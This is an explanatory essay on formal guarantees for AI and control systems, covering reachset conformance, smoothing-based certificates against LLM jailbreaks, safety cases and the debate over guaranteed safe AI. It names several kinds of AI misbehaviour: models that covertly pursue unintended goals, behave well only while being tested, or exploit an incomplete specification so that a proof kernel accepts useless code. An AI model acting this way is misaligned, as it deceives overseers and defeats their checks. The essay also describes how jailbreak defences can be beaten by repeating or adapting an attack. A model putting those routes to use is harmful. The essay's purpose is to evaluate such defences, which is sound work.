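Suppose an oven has to reach 60 °C within ten minutes and never go above 100 °C. In the model it reaches 63 °C in the first ten minutes and later peaks at 92 °C. It meets the first condition by 3 degrees and the second by 8, so the robustness value is the smaller margin, 3. If the real oven's temperature always differs from the model's by less than 3 degrees, the real oven meets the requirement too. The calculation may understate how much change the signal can tolerate, but it never overstates it.

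This robustness value applies to a single run. To cover a set of starting states, the analyst also has to show that runs from the other states stay close to the one analysed. Fainekos and Pappas, in *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, do this for linear systems with uncertain parameters by combining robustness values with approximate simulation in both directions.

A short delay can produce a large distance because the distance compares the two signals at the same moment. If a valve opens fully in an instant, but 0.1 seconds later than in the model, the gap during that time is the valve's whole range. The robustness value may then be too small to cover this gap, even if the requirement would easily allow the delay. It is better to include the delay in the model.

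Recordings also leave gaps between samples. If a temperature can change by at most 2 degrees per second and the sensor reads it every 0.1 seconds, the temperature is always within 0.1 degrees of the nearest reading. The readings therefore have to stay more than 0.1 degrees below a limit to show that the temperature never passed it.

### Enlarging a model until it contains the recordings

Another approach is to build the model error into the model. A model is *reachset-conformant* if, at every moment, its predicted set contains every output the real system could produce. The real system therefore cannot enter any region that lies outside all the predicted sets, and the proof needs no separate η. In practice, engineers add uncertain terms to the equations and widen their ranges until the predicted sets contain all the recorded behaviour.

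The simplest version uses one-step errors. From each recorded state, the engineer uses the model to predict the next state, then subtracts the prediction from the next recorded state. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) centres its disturbance set on the smallest box that contains all these errors.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tried the approach on a real car brake in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). They recorded eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h, for 1.5 seconds each, with the disc at different temperatures and in dry, wet or corroded condition. They fitted the model to six of the runs, and its predicted sets also contained the other two.

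Then they doubled the pressure controller's gain so that pressure built up faster. In a new run, the measurements fell outside the old predicted sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. To contain them, the updated model's allowance for error in the braking torque had to be increased from 0.27 to 0.73. The disc and pads hadn't changed, so a software change alone had made the old model unsafe to rely on.

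Some requirements about timing can hold for the model but fail on the real system, even if the model's predicted sets contain every real output at every moment. Suppose a model's output starts at either 1 or −1 and never changes, so its predicted set is always {1, −1}. A real system whose output jumps from 1 to −1 stays inside these sets, but it breaks the requirement "the output never changes", which holds for the model. Such requirements need *trace conformance*, which means that the model can reproduce each recorded run as a whole.

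Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compared reachset conformance with trace conformance on a simulated pendulum. The reachset-conformant model's predicted sets contained 99% of new runs, but the model could not reproduce any of them. The trace-conformant model reproduced 98%, and its sets were nearly the same size. When the sets are this close in size, trace conformance is the better choice for any requirement that relates the system's behavior at different times.

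### What a finite number of runs can establish

A single run outside the predicted sets proves that the model is not conformant, but no number of runs inside them can prove conformance, because the next run may fall outside. Testing can likewise show that a claimed η is too small, but never that it is large enough for every case.

What testing can support is a statement about how often new runs will stay inside, provided that they come from the same source as the recorded ones. If engineers fit p parameters to n runs, the average probability that a new run stays inside the predicted sets is at least

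1 − p/(n + 1).

The brake model had six uncertainty ranges and six runs, so the formula guarantees only 14%. If the six other parameters fitted to the same runs are also counted, it guarantees nothing. The two extra runs add little evidence, since even sets that contained only half of all runs would contain both a quarter of the time. Each condition in those two runs also occurred in at least one of the six, and all eight runs used the same commanded pressure. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need considerably more runs and more varied braking commands. With six parameters, the formula requires 119 runs for 95% and 599 for 99%.

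Those figures are averages over possible sets of recordings, so an unlucky set could do worse. For the pendulum, Lützow and colleagues calculate a stronger guarantee that limits this risk. With 500 runs and five parameters, they can be more than 99.9999% confident that at least 95% of new runs will stay inside the predicted sets. Raising the 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. Even then, up to 2% of new runs could leave the predicted sets, and the proof would not cover those runs, though they would not necessarily be unsafe.

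They also fitted models to 200 half-second stretches of recordings from an industrial robot. The models contained about 98% of new stretches, slightly more than the guaranteed average of about 97%. The new stretches came from the same group of recorded movements, so the result does not show how well the models would predict a different kind of movement.

Physical or operational limits can support a stronger claim than test runs alone. If a motor cannot deliver more than a certain torque, or the operator forbids flight above a certain wind speed, that limit covers cases nobody has recorded. The limit still has to hold for the machine in use as its parts wear out.

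Until engineers have new recordings after a design change, they can use their judgement to widen the predicted sets, but the wider sets carry no statistical guarantee. They can also compare measurements with the predicted sets while the machine is running. A reading outside the sets shows that the proof no longer applies, although the warning may come too late to prevent an accident.

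## Certificates for language models

The certificates described so far depend on a useful notion of distance. Two pictures that differ by one brightness step show the same thing, so a classifier should give both the same answer. Distance between texts is a much poorer guide to meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of the medical query "pain when straightening knee", which becomes "no pain when straightening knee" when one word is added. Conversely, "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" mean much the same thing but share only the word "a".

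Text is also discrete, so it has no direct equivalent of the noise that randomized smoothing adds to images, which makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker. Some methods randomly change or hide characters or words instead. Others convert sentences into lists of numbers and apply a network verifier to those.

Another difficulty is that a language model writes free text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, point out that smoothing would be useless if every differently worded answer counted as its own class. The usual solution is a judge, often a second language model, which sorts answers into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". The certificate then applies to the judge's verdict, so it is only as reliable as the judge. A robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "open gripper",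 largely avoids this problem.

### SmoothLLM and fragile prompts

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks end in a suffix, a string of characters that an attacker has optimised against the model. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents SmoothLLM, a defence that relies on such prompts being fragile:

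1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each at random.
2. Give every copy to the model and have a judge label the answers.
3. Return an answer that agrees with the majority, counting a tie as safe.

If each copy has a probability α of producing a safe answer, the probability of a safe result is

Σ (N choose t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

summed over every t from N/2 to N. With ten copies and α = 0.7, this is about 95%. With α = 0.4, it is about 37%, and using more copies makes it worse. With 50 copies it falls to about 10%, because the majority then reflects the unsafe tendency more reliably.

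The guarantee therefore depends on α. The original certificate assumes that a jailbreak is *k-unstable*, meaning that it always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Under this assumption, α is at least the probability that the random changes affect k or more characters of the suffix. For example, if SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, ten changes fall in the suffix on average. The probability of at least six is about 98%, so α is at least about 98% when k = 6.

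SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that changing a few characters makes an attack fail, whereas the smoothing theorem for images assumes nothing about the base classifier. Whether attacks are this fragile is most of what a defender would want to know. A jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a misleading story around the request, can still work after a few typing errors because its meaning remains clear.

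Even when the assumption holds, the probability applies to a single attempt. If the bound is 95% and each attempt gets fresh random changes, an attacker who sends the same prompt 14 times could have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### A guarantee fitted to past attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion parameters each. They took 500 harmful requests and used two automated attacks, one that optimises a suffix and one that rewords the request. As they changed more characters, the attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate did not drop to zero. For one model and attack, they fitted the curve

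success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. Another of their curves, for changes to a block of neighbouring characters, levels off at 4.3%.

A probabilistic assumption therefore replaces the strict one. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if a copy with at least k changed characters produces a harmful answer with probability at most ε. In the worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 5%, and the curve shows that six changes are enough. For the 240-character prompt, α is then at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

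Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies to reach a target of 95%. Their formula gives more than 99.99% for ten copies and 99.5% for two. Nearly all the remaining doubt is therefore about the 5% rather than the calculation.

That figure is flawed because the definition requires ε to hold for each suffix, but the curve shows an average over many attacks. Suppose one attack in 20 survives any number of changes and the rest never survive six. The average success rate is 5%, as required, but the majority vote stops only 95% of attacks instead of 99.99%, and an attacker who finds one of the surviving attacks succeeds every time.

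The figure also comes from attacks that were not designed to withstand random changes. The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot see the changes or adapt the suffix to them during a run, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curves may not apply to other attacks or models. The curves are a forecast for attacks that resemble past ones. They can help an organisation choose settings against known tools, but they do not limit what a new attack can do. An organisation that wanted ε below 1.3% could not use the first curve, since no number of changes brings the rate that low.

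### Repairing the copies

Random typing errors also make ordinary requests harder to understand. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. The method disturbs the characters or words in each copy of the request, then corrects the copy's spelling, paraphrases it, translates it or rewrites it in some other way. If the model refuses most of the repaired copies, the user gets a refusal; otherwise, the model answers the original request.

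The new method restores most of the usefulness lost with SmoothLLM. On an instruction-following test, GPT-3.5 scored 63.2% without a defence, 44.0% with SmoothLLM and 61.2% with the new method. In the timing test, ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for an undefended answer.

The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. Lin and colleagues prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy gets a refusal with probability

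α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper describes this bound as tight, although the exact sum shows that 0.7 is enough. More importantly, the proof doesn't show that a new jailbreak will meet either condition. To work out how much disturbance is needed, the paper assumes that the refusal rate rises by at least L for each unit of disturbance, which plays the same role as assuming k-instability. It calls L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, so it doesn't guarantee any rise.

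In the paper's own tests, when an attacker adapted to the defence, 22% of attacks on the model Vicuna and 16% of those on GPT-3.5 succeeded, compared with 60% and 40% against SmoothLLM. This is a large improvement in practice. But either some prompts did not meet the theorem's condition or repeated attempts eventually succeeded, and the theorem rules out neither.

### Hiding words

A certificate that covers every small edit, as the image certificates do, needs a different argument. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide part of the prompt instead of disturbing it. Their method leaves the system's own instructions intact, hides a random selection of the user's *tokens* (words or parts of words) in each copy of the prompt, and takes a majority vote across the copies on whether the request is harmful. Because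 models handle missing text poorly, Cheng and colleagues first train Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from fragments.

Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. A copy that hides all r of them looks the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. Let ρ be the share of such copies. In the worst case, every other vote switches from the winning side to the losing side, so the verdict is guaranteed to hold only if the winning side's lead, as a share of all votes, exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

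Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet. At their preferred setting, the model sees 70% of the tokens. For a single replaced token, ρ is then 0.3, and the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but it can't exceed 1. The proof therefore certifies nothing at this setting, yet they report an average radius of 14.6 tokens for it. Even under the mistaken condition, the radius can be at most seven tokens when all 100,000 copies agree.

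The table compares their reported radii with the largest radius that the correct condition allows for a long prompt. The accuracy figures come from a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Tokens the model sees | Exam accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens |
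| 30% | 56.1% | 21 tokens | 1 token |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 tokens | None |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 tokens | None |

A real guarantee is possible only when the model receives less than half of the prompt, and at 10% it is barely useful. The proof also compares texts position by position, so it does not properly cover insertions, since one extra word at the start shifts every later token.

The error does not affect the experiments with known attacks. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is evidence, but not a certificate, that the training works against attacks of that kind.

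### Pictures and mixed inputs

Some models accept a picture together with text, and an attacker can alter the picture to make the model comply with a harmful request. Ordinary smoothing applies to these attacks. Seferis and colleagues keep the text fixed, add noise to the picture, and have a judge label the model's answer to each noisy copy. If the majority label is "harmless", the usual formula gives an ℓ2 radius, and no change to the picture within that radius can alter the majority label.

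They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with noise of σ = 0.5. A hundred noisy copies of a picture gave about half the radius that 10,000 did, and took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors. A thousand copies took 38 seconds. For one of their example prompts, the method could not certify a harmless verdict because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy pictures.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but they assume that it errs equally often in both directions. Without that assumption, the certificate can be wrong. Suppose a judge overlooks 30% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge passes 58% of all answers. The system then gets a certificate for "harmless" although most of its answers are harmful.

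Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed system produces a verdict rather than an answer. Its certificate does not cover the model's answer to the original picture. A product that relies on the certificate has to choose which answer to show and also check that answer.

Delattre and colleagues, whose joint certificate for pictures and captions was discussed earlier, also cover changes to the text. They tested a safety filter on 400 pairs of a picture and a caption that were harmful only in combination. For the 100 pairs for which at least one method produced a certificate, the average certificate covered 3.07 extra tokens at the end of the text. With one extra token, it also covered an average change of 3.76 to the picture. Hardly any certificates covered more than about five extra tokens. The 100-character suffix in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example would typically be 20 tokens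 or more.

For changes anywhere in the text, the average certified radius was 0.33 tokens. Since a radius is a whole number of tokens, at least two-thirds of the pairs had no certificate for even one changed token. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the filter's decision between unsafe and safe. If such a change really does make a request harmless, a larger radius would force the filter to block a harmless request, so better mathematics cannot remove this limit on certificates that count edits.

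Even these radii require a very cautious filter, which blocks an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. To show with 99.9% confidence that a harmless input stays below this threshold, an operator would need to test about 150,000 copies and find none that looks unsafe. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 copies per input, which took about 500 seconds on one graphics processor.

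All these radii are measured from a particular input, which makes sense when an attacker can only alter something that already exists, such as a security camera image or a document that an assistant has to summarise. Someone who writes the whole prompt does not have that limit, so a certificate for one refused request does not guarantee that the model will refuse the same request in entirely different words.

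### Boxes of sentences

The second group of methods is meant to cover different wordings directly. An *embedding* converts a sentence into a list of numbers, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A verifier can then prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every list in a region.

The safeNLP benchmark in the VNN-COMP competition uses this approach. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that EU legislation requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other has to recognise medical queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, each network has two layers, with 128 units in the hidden layer. With 30 inputs and two outputs, each has about 4,000 parameters.

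To make a test case, the benchmark's designers take a sentence and generate variants with typing errors, altered words or new phrasing. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each variant into a point in 30 dimensions, and the designers draw the smallest box around the points. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The competition used 1,080 of these boxes.

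A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, but a sentence and its six variants supply only seven points. In an extreme case, a verifier could prove every box safe even if none contained a sentence outside the data.

Casadio and colleagues therefore also measure *generalisability*, the share of a separate set of reworded sentences that fall inside the verified boxes. They found that when the boxes around each sentence have a fixed size, smaller ones are easier to verify but contain fewer rewordings. Boxes built from variants of a sentence did better on both measures, particularly after training the network on the boxes. But the rewordings were computer-generated, so generalisability may not show how many of real users'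 questions would fall inside the boxes.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In one example, a language model was asked to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human, and it produced a question about whether the chatbot enjoys conversation. If the box includes that sentence, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. Such errors are hard to find because nobody can convert an arbitrary point in the box back into a sentence. Casadio and colleagues suggest having people check the variants, and shrinking boxes that contain known sentences from another class.

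The proof covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which maps each sentence to an embedding. Proving that the chatbot recognises every rewording of a question would also require proving that Sentence-BERT maps every rewording into a verified box, and nobody can write down the set of all rewordings.

The gap is smaller if the analyst lists the permitted changes. Casadio and colleagues describe earlier work that specifies substitutes for each word and computes bounds that cover every combination of them. Such a proof applies to real sentences, but only to those that the list can produce.

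### Failure rates over a stated source of prompts

In another approach, the developer chooses a source of prompts, such as last month's customer questions, instead of a neighbourhood. The developer draws a random sample from that source, runs the complete system on it and counts the failures. The calculation that bounds p_A in smoothing then gives an upper limit on the failure rate for the whole source. If 3,000 sampled prompts produce no failures, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

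This test needs no assumption about fragile prompts, and it covers real sentences with the meanings their authors intended. It runs the deployed program, so it also covers the embedding model and the rounding errors that most proofs leave out. If the judge misses 30% of failures, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%. If developers correct the failures they find, they need a fresh sample for the next test, because success on the old prompts no longer shows how the program performs on other prompts from the same source.

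The limit applies to the average failure rate, so at a million prompts a day it allows an average of up to 1,000 failures a day. It no longer applies when users start asking different things. It also doesn't protect against someone who searches for failures, whereas a valid certified radius holds even for the worst edit within it.

The source can also consist of attacks. If a developer runs a defended model on 500 fresh jailbreaks from a named tool and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that the tool's success rate against that model is below 0.6%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's ε depends on the same kind of sample, but testing the model directly measures the whole defence and does not assume that every prompt is equally fragile. The result applies only to that tool, used in the same way.

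## Using such a guarantee in a safety case for advanced AI

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Engineers now also write safety cases for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each one with evidence.

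A proof can be the evidence for one of those narrow claims. What it contributes to the whole is easiest to see by splitting the risk in two:

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(harm occurs although every assumption holds).

If the proof rules out the harm, the last term is zero and the other term is unchanged. If engineers think there is a one in 50 chance that their model leaves out something important, a proof about that model can't by itself support a claim that the risk is one in a million. The true risk may be far below one in 50, because a wrong assumption may not cause an accident, but showing that requires other evidence.

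### Questions for a reviewer

Anyone who reviews a safety case that contains a relaxed guarantee can ask six questions about it:

1. Which object does the proof describe? It may be a smoothed classifier, a network in exact arithmetic or a set of equations, while the product runs something else.
2. Which changes does it cover? A radius means little without its norm, and the starting set in the proof may be smaller than the one in the specification.
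3. Does the argument rely on the exact answer or the relaxed one? "Unsat" holds for the original formula, but δ-sat holds only for the weakened one.
4. Is the margin larger than all the known errors added together? Rounding, sensor errors and model errors all use up the same margin.
5. How often does the method answer "unknown" for systems that people have good reason to think safe?
6. Does the property express the harm?

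The answer to the fifth question determines how much an alarm should worry reviewers. Suppose they give a controller an 80% chance of being safe. A sound method never proves an unsafe controller safe, so an unsafe one always causes an alarm. If 95% of safe controllers also cause one, an alarm lowers the chance of safety from 80% to 79%. If 10% of safe controllers do, the chance falls to 29%. Developers can estimate this false-alarm rate by running the method on small designs that a complete method has already proved safe.

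An *uninformative guarantee* is true but leaves the safety claim about as uncertain as it was before. This happens when the margin is smaller than the model error, as with the drone whose proof leaves a margin of 0.5 metres while its real path can differ from the model by 0.6 metres. It also happens when the certified region covers a negligible share of the situations the system encounters. If that share is q, the proof alone shows only that the failure rate is at most 1 − q. CORA's cart-pole proof covers 2.6% of the benchmark's starting set, so if all starting states were equally likely, it would show only that the failure rate is at most 97.4%.

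A reviewer learns almost nothing from an analysis that raises alarms whether or not the system is safe. A proof also has little value when the property it establishes is only weakly related to avoiding the harm. For example, proving that a classifier gives consistent answers does little to rule out wrong ones.

How informative a guarantee is depends on the claim it has to support. A proof that a classifier tolerates camera shifts of up to 0.01 mm is nearly worthless for a robot that drives around a room, but it could be enough for a camera that is bolted to a frame and never moves by more than 0.005 mm.

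### A filter, a controller and an agent

A company might put a safety filter in front of a chatbot and offer a certificate that the filter's verdict is stable under small changes to the input. This claim can be true, provided the company runs the smoothed filter. But the safety case depends on the filter blocking harmful requests, and stability doesn't show that its verdicts are correct.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. An operator can act on it by sending uncertified inputs to a person or a stricter filter. But the conclusion is too strong for a filter whose certified accuracy on harmful requests is known, at least when attackers can make only small changes to an existing input.

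The claim that a learned controller stays within its limits is easier to support. Limits on pressure or distance often correspond closely to the harm they are meant to prevent, and the networks can be small enough to verify. The main weakness is in showing that the equations describe the real machine, because the evidence for this usually comes from a finite number of recordings.

With six fitted parameters, the formula requires about 600,000 test runs to guarantee that, on average, at most one new run in 100,000 leaves the model's predicted sets. Even if the proof covers every state in the model, the safety case can't claim a better figure than the evidence for the model supports.

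Engineers can also avoid verifying the learned controller. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor hands control to the backup while there is still time to recover. If engineers can prove that the backup can always recover from that point, whatever the main controller did before, the main controller can be a network of any size. The proof still depends on the equations of motion.

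Google DeepMind has published one of the more explicit arguments that a general-purpose agent will not cause catastrophic harm. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind concludes that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that this would take both the stealth of a top human expert and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and that the model does not have both. The evidence for the model's limits comes from tests on substitute tasks, not from a formal proof.

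Six outside reviewers examined this argument for three months, working about one day a week each. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises its clear structure but identifies gaps that would defeat a formal proof before it began:

- The safety case does not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
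- It does not specify whether the "model" includes the tools, long-term memory and safeguards around it.
- It covers "internal deployment" without explaining whether that means a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

A proof that the model lacks stealth would not be enough either, because stealth is a weak stand-in for the ability to do severe harm. The reviewers point to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a change went through a privileged channel without anyone hiding it, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

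Google DeepMind could answer that its safety case concerns deliberate scheming and that accidents need a separate safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether accidents were in scope. The two incidents still undermine the argument's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

Any such safety case would also go out of date. The reviewers note that developers are working to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these make a product more useful. The reviewers recommend specifying in the case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

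### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to supply the missing parts. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would set the level of risk through collective deliberation.
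- A *verifier* produces a guarantee, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. When neither is available, it can be an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as computing time increases.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot provide the same confidence. Test results carry over only if later inputs resemble the test inputs, and a system that recognises a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. They compare the progress they want to that of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure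 rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders have well-tested equations for steel and loads, and the proposal requires an equivalent for the effects of an AI agent on society, which nobody has.

The definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, by overapproximation if feasible. A "safe" verdict from the verifier would then hold in the real world, as it does with an enclosing set. But overapproximation also causes false alarms. A model of a chatbot's users would have to allow for anything a person might do with an answer. Almost any answer can contribute to some harm in a model that broad, so the verifier would return "unknown" for nearly everything. A narrower model would make proofs possible, but it might leave out the behaviour that causes the harm.

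For a robot arm behind a fence, engineers can find a workable model between these extremes, because the fence limits what can happen. Nobody has shown that such a model exists for an agent with internet access. Assigning probabilities to what people might do would reduce the false alarms, but the guarantee would then depend on those probabilities.

### The critics and the replies

In the best-known criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, when the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a verification tool had shown that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software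 would leave about 80% of the risk.

Dickson also argues that the necessary models are far out of reach. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The data needed to start a whole-body simulation are also missing. Researchers at Google took several years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Dickson expects AI to help prove theorems long before it helps much with modelling.

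Some of the proposals require less than the virus example does. One reader objected that advocates had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This guarantee requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine, but not a simulated body. It would be a real safeguard, although it would not stop a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

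Dickson also describes the advocates as promising failure rates of zero, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a limit on the probability of failure instead. The main objection still applies, because that probability is only as reliable as the world model it is based on.

Dickson also objects that someone who receives a proof about a machine or an online chatbot has no easy way to know that it describes the one they are using. Ammann largely agrees, and lists as an open problem for the programme how to give outsiders good reason to trust that a proof applies to the system in question. Dickson expects this to require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies may refuse.

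Steve Omohundro, who had earlier proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He aims to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, with software that has no security holes and hardware that puts firm limits on the computing power an AI can use. An untrusted AI could supply the designs, as long as it also supplied proofs for people to check.

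A commenter who favours verified software explained that this reply stops working when the safety condition is hard to specify. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of ordinary requests, because that would require knowing every way in which outside systems can fail.

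Proofs can protect a system even against a very capable attacker, if people can write down the system's correct behaviour. But proving that an AI is harmless to everything else in the world requires a description of everything else. Omohundro's plan is strong on protection, but another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of reach. Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge.

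In a later critique, the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses some of the same issues and calls the biological proposals wildly beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. The theorem gives reason to doubt any promise of perfection across all tasks. It does not rule out a limited guarantee, such as that a firewall never forwards a forbidden message, or a system that is allowed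 a small rate of error.

### The position in 2026

*Safeguarded AI*, the largest practical test of these ideas, has changed direction. David Dalrymple launched the £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to show that AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

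The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It has cancelled an £18 million strand on training specialised AI models and dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems, although the first-phase projects continue. Eight new projects, which share £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading candidate for a demonstration in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

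ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which made the specialised models unnecessary and cybersecurity more urgent. It does not report that modelling the physical world proved too hard. Still, the programme has moved towards systems that people can specify precisely, where Dickson expected verification to be useful.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), proofs that a model meets safety conditions assume that it will operate under the conditions analysed. Researchers have not tried such proofs against many types of adversary and cannot yet scale them to large models, and experts disagree about their promise. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) similarly finds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. It identifies more immediate uses in AI-written code, the software around a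 model and containment.

No developer of advanced AI appears to have published a safety case that relies on a formal proof of the model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues criticise the existing approach, which is mostly to argue, once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers start the argument at the design stage, and a plane's safety depends on decisions they make throughout its development. Proofs fit that older practice better, because a system is much easier to verify if its designers planned for verification.

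According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the safety frameworks of AI companies typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power. Even a developer who proved that the yearly probability of a disaster was below one in 10,000 would currently have no agreed figure to compare it with.

### What cheap proofs change

In a US military research programme, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter. But verified software was rare until recently because the work of verifying it grew steeply with its size. Ammann expects AI tools to change that.

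A small program called a *trusted kernel* checks every step of a proof written by an AI, so people need to trust only the kernel and the statement it has checked, not the AI. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, developers could verify much of the ordinary software an AI system depends on, and redo the proofs after every update.

Neural networks benefit less, because a true property may have no short proof that any known method can find. Ammann's plan relies partly on neural certificates, such as learned Lyapunov functions, which AI can search for and a checker can then confirm with much less computation. But Yarbrough and colleagues showed that this check can be impractical for large ReLU networks. AI may help more by designing controllers and certificates whose structure makes them easy to check.

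Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to choose the world model, the permitted disturbances and the property to prove. Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust becomes concentrated in specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the kernel will accept the proof. A human programmer would notice that the specification was incomplete, but an AI that searches for anything the kernel accepts might deliver that program.

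Dalrymple argues that a kernel's feedback is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is right for programs that pass the tests and fail elsewhere, but a proof offers no protection against a specification that omits part of what people want. Making proofs easier to produce could even make such omissions more common if developers write specifications faster than anyone can review them.

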